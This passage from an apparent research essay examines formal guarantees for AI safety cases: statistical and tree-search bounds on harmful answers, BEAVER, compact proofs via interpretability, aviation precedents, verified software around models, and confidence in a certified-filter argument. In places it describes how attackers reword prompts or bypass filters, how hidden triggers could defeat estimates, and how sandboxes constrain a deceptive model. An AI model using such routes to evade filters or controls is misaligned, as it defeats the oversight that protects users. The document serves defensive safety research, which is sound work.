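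ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical industries and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. The demonstrations were supposed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, that plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and the pace of progress had proved the assumption false.

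Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new aims in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the aims changed because AI progress had been faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

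Neither reason is that safety proved impossible to specify, so the change is not evidence that Dickson was right. But the new targets are easier to specify than the behaviour of a chatbot. A firewall, for example, should pass only traffic that its rules allow, and engineers can write those rules down. Similar proofs could support a frontier safety case by showing that an agent cannot open a network connection outside an approved list, whatever its weights. They would not show what the agent does over approved connections.

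## Guarantees that reach beyond one neighbourhood

Most of the certificates described so far cover inputs close to one example, but two other kinds of guarantee reach further. Some researchers bound the probability that a model answers a single prompt harmfully, counting every answer the model could give. Others prove how often a network is right across all its inputs, using knowledge of how the network works to keep the proof short.

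### What a clean test record proves

The simplest bound on harm comes from sampling. A developer runs the model $n$ times on one prompt and lets a harm oracle label each answer. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for turning such a count into limits on the true rate, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. If none of the $n$ answers is harmful, the upper limit at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

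$$1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were $p$, a run of $n$ clean answers would have probability $(1-p)^n$. The formula gives the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to $\alpha/2$, so a clean run would be very unlikely at any higher rate. For 10,000 clean answers and 99% confidence, the limit is $5.3\times10^{-4}$. At that rate, if users sent the prompt a million times a day, about 530 answers a day would be harmful.

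When the limit is small, it is close to $\ln(2/\alpha)/n$, which at 99% confidence is $5.3/n$. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about 5.3 billion clean answers to the same prompt. A developer who needs only an upper limit can use $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/2$, but this reduces the number only to 4.6 billion.

As with randomised smoothing, the limit does not depend on network size. It assumes that the answers are independent and that the tester fixed $n$ in advance, so a tester who keeps sampling until the record looks good loses the guarantee. The samples can also come from a distribution of prompts rather than a single prompt, but then the limit applies to that distribution, and an attacker can choose prompts that are rare in it.

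### Searching the tree of possible answers

Sampling gives a lower limit of zero until a harmful answer turns up, so it cannot show that a rare harm is possible. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the way there. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per answer, the tree has about $10^{640}$ complete answers. That is too many to check, but the total probability of the harmful answers found in any part of the tree is a lower bound on the probability of harm, because the unexplored part can only add to it. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 2% of the time, and then continues with a forbidden word half the time.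 The probability of harm is then at least 1%, whatever the model does in the other 98% of cases.

The method assumes that an answer stays harmful once a harmful passage has appeared, so the search can stop there and count every continuation as harmful. This assumption holds for a list of forbidden words, which most of the experiments used as the oracle. It would not hold for an oracle that detects misleading answers, because a later sentence can correct an earlier one.

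To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the two groups' average internal vectors gives a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable partial answers whose vectors point in that direction. A poor choice of direction, like a poor choice of slopes in alpha-CROWN, loosens the bound but never makes it false.

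The seven experiments used three models (Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) and gave sampling and the tree search the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The table shows five of the settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The sampling limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Model | Temperature | Harmful share of samples | Limits from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
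|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.038 | $3.8\times10^{-19}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 to 0.264 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 1.0 | 8.6% | 0.024 to 0.207 | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 1.0 | 10% | 0.027 to 0.235 | $5.7\times10^{-16}$ |

In five of the seven experiments, sampling found nothing harmful at any temperature, while the tree search almost always gave a positive lower bound. In one case, the search found a harmful answer that ordinary sampling would hardly ever have reached, because the answer came after an odd token that was improbable, though always among the ten most likely.

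The method did much worse in the last two rows, where harmful answers were common. Sampling gave a far higher lower limit there, by a factor of almost 50 trillion in the last row. The harm was probably spread over many differently worded answers, each very unlikely, and the search reached only a few of them.

The tree bound is an exact lower bound, so it can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Phi-4's low value of $2.3\times10^{-14}$ is therefore not reassuring, because it is compatible with a true rate of 26%, the upper limit from the few answers that the sampling budget allowed.

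### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound on harm has to account for the whole tree, including the unexplored part. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tracks three totals: the probability of complete answers that satisfy the oracle, the probability of those that violate it, and the probability that remains unresolved. The chance of an acceptable answer is at least the satisfying total and at most that total plus the unresolved part.

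In one of their examples, a user asks a toy model to list the files in a folder. The oracle forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, the search has found three acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one forbidden answer with probability 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91.

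BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved answer, and it stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one answer per run can reach that point in fewer runs, and that the bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt included instructions designed to make the model misbehave. A prompt counted as safe if the model provably gives an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time, and risky if that rate is provably below 90%. The table gives the verdicts for two of the tasks, avoiding insecure code and avoiding toxic text, with answers capped at 32 tokens.

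| Model | Code: safe | Code: risky | Code: unsettled | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54 | 103 | 143 | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59 | 117 | 124 | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 120 | 161 | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57 | 97 | 146 | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 155 | 120 | 1 | 279 | 20 |

These models are far larger than any that bound propagation has handled in full. BEAVER can process them because it only runs the model and reads the token probabilities, without bounding anything inside the network. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues also built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method. With the same budget per prompt, this version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every comparison, and it certified none as safe.

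However, "safe" is a weak verdict here, because it allows one answer in ten to be harmful. A stricter threshold would need a much smaller gap between the bounds, which takes much more computation. On the code task with Qwen3 4B, cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 took about five times as many runs and reduced the average gap from 0.247 to 0.153. If that trend continued, bringing the gap below one in a million would take about 25 more such cuts and roughly $10^{18}$ times as much computation. This extrapolation is crude, and some prompts are much easier. When the answer was just an email address, the average gap was at most 0.043 after 15 to 26 runs.

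Longer answers are a more serious problem. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the most likely answer falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. The search then stops before completing any answer of that length, and may leave nearly all the probability unresolved.

Harm is also easier to establish than safety. Once an answer contains a forbidden word, every continuation counts as harmful, but an answer that starts harmlessly may still turn harmful later. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 500 chains of thought from a Qwen3 reasoning model on toxic prompts and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each one. The model decided to refuse in 301 of the chains, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and each wording is too improbable for the search to resolve.

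BEAVER's verdicts on single prompts can also support a claim about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set and applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the number of risky verdicts. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy set are risky for each of the five models. Counting safe verdicts the same way would show that at least 41% of the toxicity set is safe for Qwen3 4B, the best model on that task.

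The bounds depend on the probabilities the server returned, which can vary slightly between runs for the reasons Horace He found. The bounds apply only at temperature 1, so a developer who changes the temperature has to repeat the verification.

### Model checking and automata

Engineers have long used model checkers to verify systems with random behaviour, such as communication protocols. These programs take a system's states and the probabilities of moving between them, and compute the chance that a given event ever happens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each partial answer from a language model as a state, so that an existing model checker can analyse the model. Their tool, LLMChecker, can also check conditions on the whole course of an answer, such as that its readability never drops below some level.

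LLMChecker limits the number of states by following only the most likely tokens at each step and assigning the remaining probability to an end state. A result of zero therefore applies only to the continuations it followed. Given the opening "The player won because", it reported a probability of 0.0000 that Llama 2 7B would produce text leaning towards women within five tokens. The setting required it to follow at least 80% of the probability at each step, so after five steps it could have covered as little as a third of the total. Adding the discarded probability to the result would give a valid upper bound, but the bound would be nearly useless here. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the longest answer was ten tokens. For Mistral 7B, building and checking about 260,000 states for five tokens took more than 13 hours.

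A more ambitious idea is to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that mathematicians already know how to analyse. It has a finite number of states, and each token moves it between them with certain weights. Standard algorithms can answer questions about all the texts an automaton can produce, whatever their length. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) describe how to extract such an automaton from a transformer with one layer. They rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time, tabulate the output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, and look for a small number of patterns that explain the table. If the table has exactly $r$ independent patterns, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the transformer on all texts up to that length.

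The table grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of only two tokens each, it has about $10^{20}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say this has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

They also propose a test of whether a model's outputs match a given automaton, which would need only samples. As stated, the test is supposed to accept every model within some distance of the automaton and reject every model further away. No test can do this with a fixed number of samples, because models just inside and just outside the limit are almost indistinguishable. A version that may either accept or reject models in a band around the limit might work, but the number of samples would still grow exponentially with the length of the text.

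### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

All these methods either treat the network as a black box or analyse its operations without regard to their purpose. Someone who understands why a network gives the right answer might need much less computation to prove that it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain this understanding by working out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers small enough to understand almost completely.

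The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million), rather than a property of the inputs near one example.

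Gross and colleagues found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. If the largest number is five more than the next largest, its weight is almost 500 times as large, and the copied answer is nearly always right.

The most direct proof runs the transformer on every input. A shorter one uses the structure of attention. Once the last number is fixed, each position adds a separate term to the condition for a correct answer, as in Ataei's method for heads with a fixed query. For example, suppose the input is 50, 7, 30, 12. If the transformer is right on 50, 7, 7, 12 and on 50, 30, 30, 12, it must also be right on the original, because the sum of the original's terms is the average of the sums for the other two. The full proof also accounts for the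 order of the numbers. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length.

Even cubic growth is too much for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 gives $10^{15}$ combinations. To get below cubic growth, Gross and colleagues had to use more of what they knew about the network. For example, the attention scores barely depend on the last number, so a proof can ignore that dependence and assume the worst case for the small error this causes. They compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows five, with the average accuracy that each could prove.

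| Proof strategy | Approximate arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers and assume the worst about each group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with simpler formulas for two parts of the network | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Grouping, but without separating out averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

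The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Reducing computation further lowers accuracy much more.

The last row omits a trick that shows where accuracy is lost. Suppose one part of the network contributes $-y$ and another contributes $y$ plus something tiny, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. Adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives a lower bound of about $-10$, although the true total is always close to zero. If the proof first moves the average effect of $y$ from the second part into the first, the two cancel and the bound is nearly exact. The researchers can work out where to do this if they know which quantities vary together.

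Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of similar length gave better bounds when the simplified description was closer to what the network does. A compact proof can therefore test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability needs such tests, because two research teams had published plausible but incompatible explanations of the same kind of network.

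Proving average accuracy is also different from proving robustness. An accuracy of at least 95.31% leaves up to 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without a guarantee, and the proof does not identify all the inputs on which the transformer fails, which are the ones an attacker would look for. For a language model, someone would have to define the distribution of prompts over which the average is taken.

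### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning, the build-up of worst-case errors, appeared even in these one-layer transformers. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a very simple table approximates it well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proved accuracy was trivial.

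The leftover errors look like noise, and noise mostly cancels. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. A tighter bound requires a reason why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, in which case understanding the network would not help with this part of the proof.

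Researchers have since applied compact proofs to other small networks. Yip and colleagues studied networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and Wu and colleagues studied networks that compute the operations of mathematical groups. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation can give a better bound for a proof of the same length.

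In all these cases people had to write a new proof strategy by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a few features from a shared list. The proof follows the features through the network. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ bounds the error of the description at one layer and $K_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of the next, the error there is at most

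$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l$$

where $t_l$ is the new error that arises because the features do not pass through the layer independently. The errors therefore compound with depth, as in the Lipschitz bounds of Newhouse and colleagues.

The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from all features to a neuron, so a proof that followed only that feature would miss most of the input. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the error of the crosscoder's description, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The resulting bounds are useful for a single feed-forward layer but remain vacuous for the whole model.

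### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest getting around structureless errors by estimating the typical case instead of assuming the worst. They cite 2022 work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on heuristic arguments, in which one treats quantities as independent until one finds a reason to think they are related, and then revises the estimate.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only if three internal signals are all high at once, and each is high on one prompt in 1,000. A proof based only on these three rates must allow for the signals always being high together, so its upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is one in 1,000. A heuristic argument multiplies the rates to get an estimate of one in a billion. Confirming a rate that low by sampling would take billions of safe answers, whereas the heuristic argument requires only the three rates and an examination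 of how the signals relate.

The estimate is wrong if the signals are related in a way nobody has noticed. A hidden trigger would probably relate them, since whoever planted it would have trained the model to raise all three signals at the same phrase. A developer who relied on the estimate would need to search thoroughly for such connections. Missing one would make the estimate too low, an error that a sound verifier would not make.

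## How a certificate enters a safety case

A certificate can support one claim in a safety case, but the rest of the argument has to connect that claim to the harm. Aviation engineers have the most practice at this with neural networks, because a network in an aircraft usually has few inputs and each is a physical measurement.

### Precedents from aviation

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in under 3 MB. Engineers can't fully check a network by inspecting it entry by entry, as they can a table, because it also gives advice for situations between the entries. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of these prototype networks over whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

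Two inferences that are usually harder are fairly easy in this case. The ranges describe situations that an aircraft can really be in, and nobody can get around them by rewording the input, as they might with a prompt to a language model. The property also rules out plainly dangerous advice. The inference from the network to the whole system is harder, because a proof that the network advises a turn does not show that the two aircraft miss each other. That depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the network advises over the next minute. Julian and Kochenderfer dealt with this in 2019 by combining bounds on the network's advice with a model of the aircraft's motion.

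In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed that the aircraft carry the networks together with part of the original tables, and use the tables wherever the verifier could not show that the networks' advice was acceptable. The verifier would have less to prove, because an unproved region would take up more memory but would not make the system less safe. A language model has no trusted table to fall back on. It can only refuse, and it would have to refuse nearly every prompt if it answered only those with a certificate.

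In a 2023 report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods using a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They drew on knowledge of bearings to specify properties beyond robustness, for example that signs of greater wear should never lengthen the estimate. If the network were trained on mislabelled data, it might still be proved robust, but a proof of this property could well fail.

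Under AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, developers start from the hazards of the whole system, derive safety requirements for the network from them, and then verify the network against those requirements by testing, proof or both. A developer who certifies a camera network would therefore choose the radius $\epsilon$ from the noise and glare that the camera will encounter. Much of the research on certificates instead reports whatever radius the verifier can prove. Text has no physical noise from which to derive a radius.

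### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

A certificate rarely covers every input, so an assessor needs to know how much the uncovered ones matter. Zhao, Huang, Dong and colleagues, who work on the reliability of neural networks, use an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in actual use. They divide the inputs into small regions. If $p_i$ is the probability that an input falls in region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network fails on an input from that region, the overall probability of failure is

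$$\sum_i p_i\lambda_i$$

Suppose a verifier has proved correct behaviour in regions that make up 90% of use. The failure rate there is zero, so the overall rate cannot exceed 10%, even if the network fails on every other input. That limit is far too high for aviation, where the target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours, but testing can lower it. If 10,000 test runs drawn from the other 10% of use produce no failures, the Clopper-Pearson method puts the failure rate there below $5.3\times10^{-4}$ at 99% confidence, and so the overall rate below $5.3\times10^{-5}$. Without the certificate, the developer would need 100,000 runs without a failure to get the same limit.

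All of this depends on the profile. If the certified regions turn out to make up only 60% of use, the bound without tests rises from 10% to 40%. The test results may also stop applying, because the mix of inputs in the uncertified regions has probably changed. Another problem is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs and soon becomes too large to go through one by one. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions, which a computer can handle, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph gives $10^{3072}$.

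Radar records are a fair guide to future aircraft encounters, but a general-purpose model has no comparable record. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*: developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, its behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks shift with fine-tuning and with the software around it. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not be told when that model changes.

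Attackers are a worse problem, because once they learn which prompts the certificate covers, they will send different ones. For their requests, the certified share can fall to zero and the bound on failure can rise to 100%. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from such an attacker, and the certificate covers 90% of everyone else's requests. The bound averaged over all users is still about 10%, but the attackers may cause nearly all of the severe harm. An average over ordinary use is therefore the wrong measure of risk for weapons and cyberattacks.

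A narrower product receives a steadier range of inputs. The case study by Lee and colleagues examines an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, and its inputs are documents of a familiar kind. But the bidders write those documents and have money at stake, so I don't expect past tenders to show what a dishonest bidder might try.

 

### Which part of the system to certify

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of safety argument: inability (the system lacks the ability to cause the harm), control (safeguards prevent the harm) and trustworthiness (the system would not cause the harm even though it could).

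Robustness certificates add little to an inability argument. The cyber misuse case that Barrett and colleagues examine claims that the model would not help attackers even without safeguards. Certifying that the model refuses stably doesn't support this claim, because a model that refuses may still be able to write malware. A trustworthiness argument would need a specification of honesty or good intentions, which nobody has written. Certificates are best suited to control arguments, because they can be applied to a safeguard that is much smaller than the model.

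| Part of the system | What developers can prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | stable labels near one input, for small models; bounds on short answers to one prompt, for large ones | new prompts, long answers, the definition of harm |
| Input filter or probe | that a verdict survives a limited change | rewording, and whether the verdict is right |
| Surrounding software | that code obeys a stated rule for all inputs up to some size | the content of permitted answers |

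An advantage of a filter is that the developer can design it so that its robustness can be proved. Certified training reduces accuracy, but a loss that would make the main model unusable may be tolerable in a filter backed by a second, uncertified one. However, a small filter is sometimes only the last part of a large one, as with the sentence classifiers in the verification competition. The proof then doesn't cover the part that processes the raw text.

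### Verified software around the model

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster than proofs about neural networks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each fuzz test already defines which code to run and what counts as a failure, so most of the work of writing a specification was done before Claude began. Anthropic turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.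 Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them with its kernel, the small core that an assessor has to trust.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The project took a few weeks.

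EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. The theorems cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different code, so a company could not simply apply the proofs to its own machines. A program that never crashes can also still give wrong answers, but for the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format.

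These results matter for a frontier safety case because a model depends on a lot of ordinary code. A chatbot that accepts files needs libraries to read them, and a memory error in one of them could let an attacker take over the server, switch off the filter or steal the weights. An agent that runs its own programs needs a sandbox it cannot escape. A proof about the sandbox does not depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even for a deceptive model, as long as the model has no way around the sandbox.

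Software written for agents has bugs of its own. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but point out that finding bugs does not establish that the code is correct. Like Keles, they think the hard part is now getting the formal model of the code and the specification right. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the fuzz-test project supports their point, since it went quickly partly because people had already written the tests.

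RAND, an American research organisation, consulted 23 experts for a June 2026 report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a separate design for data centres that could protect model weights from the most capable states. It combines one-way data links with formally verified protocols between the parts of the system. The design requires fixed software and limited connectivity. Fixed software makes proofs easier to maintain, since every update can invalidate them, but it is a poor fit for AI companies, which change their products every few weeks.

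### An argument for a certified filter

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot does not help attackers build biological weapons. Its specialists write 1,000 dangerous requests, and the developer puts an erase-and-check filter in front of the model. The filter flags 980 of the requests, and the proof shows that it would still flag each of those 980 with any suffix of up to 20 tokens added. The five inferences are the steps of the argument, and each has at least one serious defeater.

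| Step | Evidence | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation is right | the proof and a run on each request | a programming error skips one of the shortened versions | a machine-checked proof of the code |
| The deployed filter matches | a hash of the weights, random reruns | under heavy load, the server skips the filter | block the prompt if the filter does not finish |
| Real attacks are covered | logs of past attacks | attackers reword the request | none from this certificate |
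| The verdict excludes the harm | specialists' labels | harmless-looking questions add up to a recipe | monitoring across whole conversations |
| The guarantee carries over | a map of all routes to the model | uploaded documents bypass the filter | a proof that every route passes through it |

The developer can resolve the defeaters in the first two rows and the last row with ordinary engineering. Further work on this certificate cannot resolve the rewording defeater, so the developer has to accept the risk, add another safeguard or make a smaller claim. The smaller claim might be that no suffix of up to 20 tokens gets any of the 980 requests past the filter. That claim is well supported, and it rules out an attack that a program can carry out thousands of times an hour.

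An attacker needs only one of the 20 requests that the filter missed, so a certified rate of 98% does not mean that 98% of attackers fail. But the developer knows which 20 they are. It can retrain the filter on them or add rules for them by hand, though it cannot do this for dangerous requests that its specialists never thought of.

False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If it passes 97% of harmless prompts and the chatbot receives a million of them a day, it blocks about 30,000 by mistake. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that an operator may stop when the burden of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Blocking 30,000 harmless prompts a day is probably not disproportionate for a filter against biological weapons, but it probably is for a filter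 against rude jokes.

### How much confidence the chain gives

An assessor can put a number on each of the five steps, namely the confidence that it holds if all the earlier ones do. For the broad claim that the chatbot does not help attackers, the values might be 0.99 for the calculation, 0.95 for the match with the deployed filter, 0.3 for the coverage of real inputs, 0.5 for the property and 0.8 for the step to the whole system. These are illustrations, not measurements. Because each one is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent:

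$$0.99\times0.95\times0.3\times0.5\times0.8\approx0.11$$

The next table shows how far different improvements would raise the result.

| Improvement | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.113 |
| A perfect verifier | 0.114 |
| A perfect verifier and an exact match with the deployed filter | 0.120 |
| Coverage of real inputs raised from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.226 |
| Confidence in the property raised from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.203 |
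| The last two together | 0.406 |

A perfect verifier adds about one tenth of a percentage point. Most research on certificates goes into better verifiers, but work on input sets and definitions of harm would help more for a claim like this one. A better verifier can help indirectly if it allows proofs over larger input sets, but that gain belongs to the third step.

The figure of 0.11 is the confidence that this argument establishes the claim. It does not mean that the chatbot has an 89% probability of being unsafe, because the claim may be true for other reasons. Barrett and colleagues compare such figures to a forecaster's track record. When a forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 predicts sunshine, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is rather than the weather itself.

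Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. The assessor checks that the argument is logically sound, searches for defeaters, and only then estimates how much doubt remains. Two simple ways to combine the estimates are to multiply the confidences, or to add up the doubts and subtract the total from one. When Barrett and colleagues applied both to a seven-part fragment of a cyber misuse case, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each part. The chain of five steps would need about 99% in each step for the same overall confidence. With the illustrative values, the doubts add up to 1.46, so the second method gives no confidence.

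They doubt that anyone can reach such levels for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has far more than seven parts. However, their result assumes that every part has to hold. It may be easier to reach high confidence if several different arguments support the same claim. Suppose the developer also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, and this alone gives a confidence of 0.6. If the two arguments were independent, the certificate would raise the total from 0.6 to

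$$1-(1-0.6)(1-0.113)\approx0.65$$

That contribution is modest, and it would be smaller if both arguments relied on the same specialists' judgment of which requests are dangerous, because one mistake could then defeat both.

A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. For the narrow claim about suffixes, the set of inputs matches the claim by definition, and the harm is only that a listed request gets past the filter. If confidence in the third and fourth steps is then 0.98 and 0.9, the product rises to 0.66. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice between a strong claim with low confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence. A reader may remember the higher number but forget how narrow the claim was.

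It is harder to decide where the numbers should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried having several language models play the part of an expert panel, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But the estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. The exercise may be more useful for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by their effect on confidence, their effect on the logic, how likely they are to hold up and how much work they would take to resolve. On these criteria, the developer should start with the server that skips the filter under load, because that defeater is likely, damaging and easy to fix.

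Frontier AI has no standard that specifies how much assurance is enough, as DO-178C does for aircraft software and ISO 26262 does for the electronics in cars. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that machine learning in safety-critical systems generally still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods. Until these exist, the developer decides whether 0.65 is enough.

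### How assurance specialists regard formal evidence

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at York, expect that formal methods "will likely struggle" with general-purpose networks, because people have long doubted whether these methods are practical even for more modest software. That reason has weakened since they published their critique in March 2026, because Claude's proofs for 123 libraries are the kind of work that used to be impractical. Their conclusion about networks still looks right, but for other reasons. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper, and nobody can specify most of the harms.

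Their main complaint is that frontier AI developers' safety cases mostly rest on testers finding nothing wrong with a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and pre-release tests are only one part of the argument. A certificate added at the end would have the same weakness as the developers' tests. It would fit the York approach better if the developer had planned for it, for example by choosing a filter that a verifier can handle, training it with the verifier's bound and deciding in advance what would happen to prompts without a proof.

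Feakins and colleagues also found a cyber misuse safety case with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim it supports, that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This mistake is easier to make with certificates than with most evidence, because a theorem looks like a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues also warn that splitting a safety case into separate components can hide how the parts affect one another. For example, if developers trust a certified filter enough to relax the main model's own refusals, the product could become less safe than it was without the certificate.

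Safety cases also have to stay valid for as long as the product is in use. NIST's advice is to keep updating guardrails, and each update to certified weights requires a new certificate. For erase-and-check this takes little compute, since the developer only has to run the new filter once on each of the 1,000 listed requests. With proofs as slow as those for GPT-2 medium's attention heads, the same job would take one machine a month, and the developer might change the model again before it finished.

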